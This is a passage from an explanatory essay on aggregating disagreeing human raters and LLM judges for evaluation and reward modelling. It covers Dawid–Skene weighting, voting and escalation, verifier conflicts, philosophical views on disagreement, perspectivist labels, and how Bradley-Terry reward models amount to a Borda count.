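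Step 3 multiplies the share of outputs that are correct by the chance that each rater would give the observed verdict on a correct output. It then does the same for wrong outputs and compares the two products. Passonneau and Carpenter give numbers that we can apply to approvals. Suppose that 20% of outputs are correct and that three raters have these habits:

| Rater | Approves correct outputs | Approves wrong outputs | Verdict on this output |
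|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 40% | Approve |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | Approve |
| Cleo | 90% | 20% | Reject |

For a correct output, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. For a wrong one, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The chance that the output is correct is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters approved it. The low share of correct outputs explains part of this, but even if half of all outputs were correct, the chance would be only 34%. Cleo rarely rejects good work, so her rejection outweighs two approvals from raters who often pass bad work.

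The method can also use ratings from raters who are reliably wrong. These are as informative as ratings from raters who are reliably right, provided that the method has correctly identified which raters are which. A rater who approves everything has no influence on the result.

According to *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016), if step 2 gets the error rates right, the label estimates in step 3 are as accurate as possible. Whether step 2 gets them right depends on several assumptions.

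We have to assume that most raters are better than chance. Otherwise we couldn't choose between the model's solution and one that swaps "correct" and "wrong" throughout and reverses every rater's error rates to match, since both fit the verdicts equally well. The starting guess also matters, because the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best fit, as *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) notes.

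The model also needs enough verdicts. On a five-point scale, it needs 25 rates for each judge, and a few hundred outputs provide little data for most of them. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces the number of rates by using the order of the scale, such as 4 lying between 3 and 5, which the original model ignores.

The most important assumption is that raters err independently once we fix the true answer. Suppose five of nine judges make the same mistake on some outputs. They form a majority on those outputs, so the first guess matches their answer. Step 2 then rates those five as accurate and the other four as careless, and the next round gives the five even more weight. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three judges in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label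 with near certainty, even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge. They also prove that adding judges needn't help.

In Kohli's main test, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did best on one of the other sentence tests, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, are more optimistic. Their method looks for several hidden influences on the judges' scores, including quality and shared biases such as a liking for long answers. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. But the scores alone don't show which influence is quality. By default, the method picks the strongest one for continuous scores, which works if judges respond to accuracy more than to anything else they have in common. If they respond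 more to confident prose, it will pick that. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated outputs when there is reason to worry about this. That requires information from outside the panel, which Kohli also needed to find the best judge.

### When the parts pass and the whole fails

A rubric can produce a disagreement that isn't between any two raters. Suppose an answer to the footbridge question passes only if it names the right cause and all of its quotations are accurate. Three raters judge it:

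| Rater | Right cause? | Accurate quotations? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but most raters judge that the answer meets the first requirement, most judge that it meets the second, and most judge that it fails overall. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it in courts, where most judges on a panel may find that there was a valid contract and most may find that the defendant broke it, while most vote that the defendant isn't liable.

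A developer must take the majority vote either on each part or on the whole. If both parts are matters of fact, we can ask which method leads to fewer mistakes. Suppose each rater is right about each part 70% of the time, independently.

| The answer really meets | Passes by votes on the parts | Passes by votes on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 61% | 49% |
| One requirement | 17% | 11% |
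| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the parts passes more good answers and more bad ones than voting on the whole. It suits a developer who has many good outputs and strongly wants to keep them, while voting on the whole suits one who mainly worries about false positives. Voting on the parts also provides reasons for the result. If the developer in the example reports that the answer failed, they can't name a requirement that the majority thought it missed.

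### Voting, escalating and abstaining

Majority voting is easy to apply, and it works well against quirks that only one judge has. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), one of three LLM judges was noticeably stricter than the others, and a majority vote keeps that judge from failing an output on its own. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, applies the same idea by taking the median of three judges' scores. If one of the judges comes from the same company as the model being judged, the benchmark excludes it and averages the other two scores.

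The alternatives to majority voting take more work or leave some outputs without a verdict. Kraus and Kroll list several for cases where disagreement is only error: raters can discuss the item, another person can break the tie, or the organisers can set the item aside. We can compare the main options on the 1,000 sentence items in Kohli's main test if we assume, generously, that experts are always right. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on about 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

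| Procedure | Items experts review | Items with a verdict | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 1,000 | 280 |
| Abstain unless the judges are unanimous | 0 | 319 | 29 |
| Send split items to experts | 681 | 1,000 | 29 |
| Send everything to experts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Abstention gives a user fewer but better verdicts. It is riskier in a benchmark, because judges tend to split on the hard items, and removing those makes every model look better. Escalation, where people review only the disputed items, removes nine tenths of the errors here but requires people to review two thirds of all items.

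Neither procedure addresses the 29 unanimous mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure based on how the votes split gives the same value to a panel that is unanimously right and one that is unanimously wrong. The only way to find such mistakes is to review some undisputed items. Reviewing a random 50 of the 319 would turn up four or five mistakes on average, enough to warn a developer who had assumed there were none.

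A verifier can replace the experts on tasks that have one. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model without an answer key by treating its most common answer to each problem as correct. That answer was wrong for 26% of one set of mathematics problems and 73% of a harder set. When the method accepted the most common answer only if the proof checker Lean verified a proof of it, models did about as well as those trained with the real answer key.

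### When a person and a verifier conflict

Whether a person should overrule a verifier depends on which kind of error each tends to make. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while test suites mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a rater approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer checker passes 1% of wrong answers. It rejects 10% of right answers in mathematics and 50% in general science, which is close to the rates that researchers have measured. If the rater's and the checker's mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a disputed answer is right is:

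| | Mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approves, checker rejects | 23% | 60% |
| Rater rejects, checker passes | 93% | 88% |

The checker's verdict should be preferred in three of these four conflicts. The exception is a science answer that the checker rejects and the rater approves, because the checker has probably failed to recognise a right answer written in a different way.

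A pass from a test suite deserves less deference. A programmer who rejects `largest` after it passes its tests can name the input [−4, −2], and anyone can run the program on it to settle the disagreement without comparing track records. When a mathematician disagrees with a proof checker, the answer depends on the objection. If the objection is that the formal statement isn't the intended theorem, there is no conflict, because the kernel doesn't check that. If it is that the proof contains a false step, the mathematician is probably wrong about the formal proof, though perhaps right about the version on paper.

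A rule for overruling verifiers should be able to overturn approvals as well as rejections. TinyV sends an answer to a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But TinyV can only turn rejections into approvals, and nobody has reported how many of the new approvals are mistaken.

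### Should a disagreement change your mind?

Philosophers have debated an idealized form of this question, which is how confident epistemic peers should remain when they disagree. Epistemic peers are people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to be right about it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45.

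On conciliatory views, both should become less confident. The strongest version is the equal weight view, which PhilPapers summarises as "splitting the difference". Here that means regarding $43 and $45 as about equally likely, not settling on $44. On steadfast views, it is at least sometimes rational to keep your own verdict.

The case for conciliation is easiest to see over many meals. If the friends are equally reliable, each is right in about half of the disputes where one of them is right, so someone who stays 90% confident in every dispute is far too confident. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that the sum itself gives the friend who did it properly a good reason to believe $43, and the other friend's mistake doesn't weaken that reason. Some philosophers take a middle position and hold that the better supported someone's original belief was, the less they have to revise it.

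Critics have strongly challenged the conciliatory view. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists three problems: people's beliefs would shift with the opinions of others, the view could leave us sceptical about everything that people dispute, and a conciliationist who meets a steadfast peer should apparently stop being a conciliationist. Justin acknowledges that someone has already written the view's obituary, but defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

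The conciliatory advice also applies when the other party is a verifier, even though a verifier isn't a peer, since it has no beliefs and its error rates differ from the rater's. The rater should give its verdict as much weight as its record deserves. A rater who approves a mathematics answer and then learns that the checker in the table above rejected it should lower their confidence in the answer to about 23%. Christensen adds that reasons for discounting the other party must be independent of the reasoning in dispute. A rater can therefore discount the verdict because the checker can't read an answer that ends in a full stop, but not because the rater already believes the answer is right.

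On the steadfast view, a rater who has worked through the problem correctly may keep trusting that work. This is most plausible in extreme cases. If one of the friends announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill, the other needn't become less sure of $43. When Lean's kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction in July 2026, nobody had to consider whether the contradiction might be true. Conciliationists can usually agree about such cases, because the rater has plenty of independent reason to think the other verdict is wrong.

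The steadfast view permits raters to keep their judgments in a disagreement if they reasoned well, but a developer writing a rule for a thousand raters can't see who did. The developer can see how often raters turned out to be right in earlier disagreements of the same kind, so the rule will have to rely on that.

The philosophical debate is about what to believe while the evidence stays the same, but raters can usually get more evidence. Suppose the rater who approved the answer "corrosion" learns that the answer checker rejected it. A conciliationist would tell the rater to be less sure, while a steadfast philosopher would ask whether a three-minute search for one word was good reasoning. In either case, the rater can go back to the report and check the answer.

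## When there may be no single right verdict

The rater who approved "corrosion" can check the council's report, but no document can show whether a joke is funny. If two careful raters disagree about a joke, perhaps neither is wrong. A developer who assumes that one of them must be wrong will train a model towards a single right answer that may not exist.

### Why careful raters differ

| Source of the difference | An output | What the raters think |
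|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Asked how big Georgia is, a model answers "about 69,700 square kilometres" | One thinks of the country and passes it. The other thinks of the US state, which is more than twice as large |
| Vague standard | Asked for a short summary, a model writes 180 words | Both count 180 words, but only one calls that short |
| Taste | A model writes a joke for a retirement speech | Only one finds it funny |
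| Value | A user distrusts their sister's fiancé and asks whether to tell her. A model advises speaking up | One puts honesty first, the other family peace |

Developers can often deal with ambiguity and vagueness. Once the user says which Georgia they mean, the answer is right or wrong. A developer can define "short" as "under 200 words", although 210 words would have been nearly as reasonable a limit. Neither remedy helps with the joke, because two people can understand it equally well without both finding it funny. The advice about the fiancé is a mixed case, since the raters may also disagree about a fact, such as whether the sister would stop speaking to the user.

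Researchers call differences like these label variation when they come from defensible readings or values and not from mistakes.

### Disagreement as information

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) made an early argument for keeping such differences between raters. Aroyo and Welty asked crowdworkers and medical experts how two terms in a sentence were related. One sentence said that kidney patients given a certain drug showed signs of a disease. Some people labelled the disease as caused by the drug and others labelled it a side effect, and most experts couldn't tell which the sentence expressed. Everyone agreed on the relation in a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but they split over one that said people had used DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. The split was useful because it identified the second sentence as unclear.

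Aroyo and Welty also found that detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines treated all locations as permanent, so annotators had to record Monica Lewinsky as being in Washington even though the sentence said she had gone elsewhere to get away from the city.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative". Their examples support only the weaker claim that there may be no single answer to what a sentence expresses. Whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on how a crowd reads a sentence about DDT. Their results also rely on this distinction between what a sentence expresses and what is true. Experts sometimes marked a causal link because they knew it was real, even though the sentence didn't state it, and Aroyo and Welty treat this as a weakness of expert labels.

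Some researchers keep each rater's verdict instead of merging them all into one label, an approach they call perspectivist. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that the usual idea of ground truth still treats human disagreement as technical noise.

### A ground truth for each rater

Keeping every verdict means keeping the careless ones too. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate a rater's considered view from that rater's errors. Their model of a label is

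$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

- $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$.
- $\mu_j$ is the reading of the item that people share.
- $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's stable departure from that reading. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never.
- $\beta_j$ is the item's own difficulty. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic.
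- $\rho_i$ is the rater's habitual error, such as missing sarcasm.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing lapse, for example from tiredness.
- $f$ is the process that turns all this into one of the available labels.

The sum $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$ is the rater's individual ground truth. If a rater considers sarcasm offensive but doesn't notice it in "Whatever you say, boss" and clicks "not offensive", they have made a mistake by their own standard.

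Chew and colleagues applied these ideas to a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs. They also explained their answers, and two months later reviewed the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs. This difference comes partly from the method, since the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of labels. But the odds that people later rejected their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, so they tended to keep readings that others didn't share.

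Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths than one shared truth, but the evidence is mixed. They had said that if truths were individual, variation between labellers, and between particular pairs of people, would be much larger than variation between items. The variances were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strictly each person reviewed the answers.

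Other evidence also suggests that raters' differences are stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to recognise which of four people had written a label and explanation. The program was right 57% of the time when given one example and 96% when given a group of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy probably comes from writing style, since one person wrote longer explanations and another used "I" more often.

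Stability also doesn't show whether a rater is reading an item differently or repeating a mistake. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, a rater twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. In another, a rater twice marks "You're being ridiculous" as not offensive. Both raters are consistent, but Chew and colleagues call the first rater's verdict an error and the second's an interpretation. They could make that distinction because they already knew the vitamin D question has a right answer. They acknowledge that people may also agree with each other because they share a bad rule of thumb.

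### Or is it mostly noise?

Other researchers think that much of the disagreement should be fixed. Kraus and Kroll point out that unclear instructions and inattention produce disagreement even on simple tasks, and they reject the view that every label in a subjective task is equally valid. They place tasks on a scale. One end covers things anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document. The middle covers patterns that guidelines can mostly define, such as what an image shows, and the far end covers judgments that draw on a person's background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about the name count is noise, but disagreement about the remark may be worth keeping, although some of it will still come from inattention.

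In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blame weak reward models partly on poor quality control, and their results suggest that cleaning up preference data helps. Their annotators followed a strict protocol that required a search engine for factual claims, and language models extended those judgments to a much larger collection. The team kept 26 million of 40 million preference pairs. A fairly small reward model trained on the kept pairs beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks, and further tests indicated that the protocol itself contributed. But most such benchmarks record one response as better, so the results can't show whether the discarded preferences were errors or minority tastes.

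Both sides have good evidence, mostly about different tasks. A developer can run a small pilot, clarify the instructions and ask raters to reconsider their labels. Disagreement that disappears when someone points out a misreading was noise. If disagreement disappears only because a new rule forbids one of the readings, the developer has chosen a reading and should say so.

### Can both raters be right?

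Suppose Ann says the retirement joke is funny and Ben says it isn't. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement if the two really disagree and neither has made a mistake. Ariadna Pop contrasts it with a dispute about a university department's address, where we would suspect somebody was confused. According to Wright, most theorists have come to reject the idea of faultless disagreement as incoherent.

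Contextualists hold that "funny" refers to a standard that depends on who is speaking. If Ann means "funny to me" and Ben means "not funny to me", both are right. But then they don't disagree. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) compares them to two people, one of whom says "My name is John" while the other says "My name is not John". A contextualist can answer that people in a conversation are talking about a sense of humour they share, or are trying to establish one. MacFarlane replies that people also disagree outside conversations, as when an adult overhears children laughing at knock-knock jokes. Raters who never meet can likewise disagree without having a conversation.

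MacFarlane's alternative is relativism. Ann accepts and Ben rejects the same claim, which is true relative to her sense of humour and false relative to his. Accepting and rejecting the same claim isn't enough for disagreement, though. If you say at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and I deny it at three, we needn't disagree. MacFarlane's working account therefore adds that the two verdicts can't both be accurate. Ann's and Ben's verdicts meet this condition because no single sense of humour makes both accurate, though each is accurate by the speaker's own. Wright argues that relativism still doesn't make sense of faultless disagreement. One difficulty is that Ben has said something false by Ann's standard, so she can't easily add that he made no mistake.

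Expressivists say Ann is expressing amusement and isn't stating anything true or false. On this view, she and Ben differ as two people do when only one laughs. This explains why neither has the facts wrong, but people also use "funny" without being amused, as in "if the joke is funny, put it at the start".

Suppose Ann calls a chatbot's reply offensive and Ben disagrees. "Offensive to me" is a poor paraphrase of Ann's verdict, because she might not feel hurt herself. A contextualist can appeal to a group's standard instead, which makes the question largely about how that group reacts. Relativism seems less attractive than it did for the joke. If Ann thinks the reply demeans disabled people, she will probably say that Ben's standard is worse than hers, not merely different. Expressivism does better here, because Ann is condemning the reply and Ben is tolerating it, and a developer can't both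 block it and send it. But none of the three views makes Ben faultless if he doesn't know that a word in the reply is a slur.

The three views have much the same consequence for anyone who stores labels. The label "funny" is incomplete without a record of whose sense of humour it reflects.

### When every majority loses to another

Developers usually want one model, so they have to combine raters' preferences. Suppose the model could advise the user who distrusts the fiancé to speak up, to ask the sister a gentle question first, or to say nothing.

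| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Ask first | Say nothing | Speak up |
| Second | Speak up | Ask first | Say nothing |
| Worst | Say nothing | Speak up | Ask first |

Ann and Ben prefer asking to speaking up. Ann and Cleo prefer speaking up to saying nothing. Ben and Cleo prefer saying nothing to asking. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. No reward model's scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because asking would have to score higher than speaking up, speaking up higher than saying nothing, and saying nothing higher than asking.

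In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With at least two people and three options, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following:

1. It always produces a consistent collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
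4. No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but fails the first, as the cycle shows. Preferences can still be combined, but Arrow's theorem means that every method fails at least one of the conditions, so someone has to choose which to give up.

### The vote inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed which method developers use when they train an ordinary reward model, often without realising it. It is the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. With three options, each voter gives two points to the best and one to the second. Suppose five raters rank the same three replies:

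| | Three raters | Two raters | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak up | Best | Worst | 6 |
| Ask first | Second | Best | 7 |
| Say nothing | Worst | Second | 2 |

Speaking up is the first choice of three raters out of five, but asking first wins.

Nobody counts points in RLHF. However, when the Bradley-Terry scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, every output $y$ satisfies

$$\text{average of } P(y \succ z) \;=\; \text{average of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

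where $z$ runs over all the outputs and $y$ counts as tying with itself. This follows from setting the derivative of the training loss to zero. The left side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins, which puts outputs in the same order as Borda points. The right side is the share that the reward model predicts, and it rises with $r(y)$. So the output with the most Borda points gets the highest score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments.

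The scores that best fit the five raters' preferences are about 1.55 for asking first, 1.24 for speaking up and 0 for saying nothing. The reward model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer asking first to speaking up, but 60% prefer speaking up.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) find this outcome counterintuitive in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, which uses the same five rankings with colours as the options. The outcome isn't obviously worse, since asking first is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda winners as compromises, and mention the old criticism that they can be bland. A more troubling problem is that the result depends on an option hardly anyone wants. Without "say nothing", speaking up would have won by three votes to two. This matters in training, where the alternatives are whatever the model happened to write.

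Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the two raters in the minority really preferred speaking up to silence and said so, speaking up would get 8 points and win. By ranking it last instead, they make asking first win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models have to score related texts in related ways, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make them rank one output above another that every rater prefers. The ranking also depends on how developers collect labels. If they record only the majority's choice for each pair, the reward model ranks outputs by how many pairs they win, which puts speaking up first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026)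 cites a result that RLHF also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, so the data contain no vote margins.

None of these methods accounts for how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, and a poorer student may miss the chance to attend college so that most users have a little less to read. Comparisons alone can't show that the information matters much more to the poorer student.

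### What developers can do instead

One response is to predict the spread of verdicts instead of one score. Aroyo and Welty found that about 15 workers per sentence were enough to show the spread in their task. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give a range of scores for each output, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that scored replies by the low end of the predicted range did so for 13%, and was only two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. The developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement that a spread shows, and using the low end here gave more weight to the raters who objected.

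Another response is to name the people whose verdict counts. Kraus and Kroll recommend raters who represent the eventual users. For a private poem that means one reader, and for a hospital's chatbot it might mean patients. This makes the standard much clearer, but well-off students would still outvote the others if the developer defined the relevant people as "our users".

Developers can also train separate reward models for groups with different preferences, or adapt one to each user. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use these models, such as showing a user several answers or choosing the model that best fits what the user has said. Two people can then both get advice they consider good. But users may see only views they already hold, and a developer who personalises facts as well as tastes will give some people false answers.

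If everyone must get the same system, people can agree on a rule for combining their preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries, which choose an output at random. The probabilities are set so that, on average, no other output or lottery would beat the choice in a majority vote. For the five raters, this rule always selects speaking up. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, it gives each reply a one-in-three chance. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes and each supplies one anonymous comparison, no rule guarantees a noticeably smaller worst-case loss in average satisfaction than maximal lotteries. But two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers. Such variation seems acceptable for a poem but less so for guidance about a sister.

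I would rather have a stated rule than an accidental one, even if the stated rule is the Borda count, because people can object to a stated rule before training starts. If a group adopted the rule fairly, the result can count as right for that group in the way that a lottery winner is the right winner, but this doesn't show that the advice is wise.

### Does this give up on correctness?

Critics worry that if each rater has an individual truth, anyone can defend any verdict as "true for me". The philosopher Harvey Siegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it is hard to say what "true for me" means beyond "I believe it". Plato made a related objection to Protagoras, who taught that whatever people believe is true for them. Most people believe Protagoras was wrong, so he has to accept that his doctrine is false for them. The claim that all truth outside mathematics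 is relative faces the same difficulty, because it is not itself a mathematical claim.

The objection is convincing against relativism about everything, but much less convincing against the claim that some questions lack a single answer. In matters of taste, there is also a reply to Siegel's point. Ben can misread a punchline, just as the user misread the last line of the dog poem, so "funny to Ben" means more than "Ben believes that it's funny".

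Aroyo and Welty reject careless work too. They set aside the least clear sentences, then label workers low quality if they regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. This could occasionally exclude a thoughtful person with unusual views.

Claims about people's verdicts can also be true or false. If a developer predicts that 70% of patients will find a reply offensive and a good survey finds that 20% do, the prediction was wrong, even if there is no single right verdict on whether the reply is offensive.

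The critics are right to worry about applying these ideas to the wrong question. Two of the five readers of the council's report chose corrosion because the inspection may have led the insurer to withdraw. If they are answering a question about the underlying cause instead of the immediate one, the developer should reword the question. If they mean that the council acted because of the corrosion, they are making a claim about the council's reasons, and reading carefully doesn't make that claim true for them.
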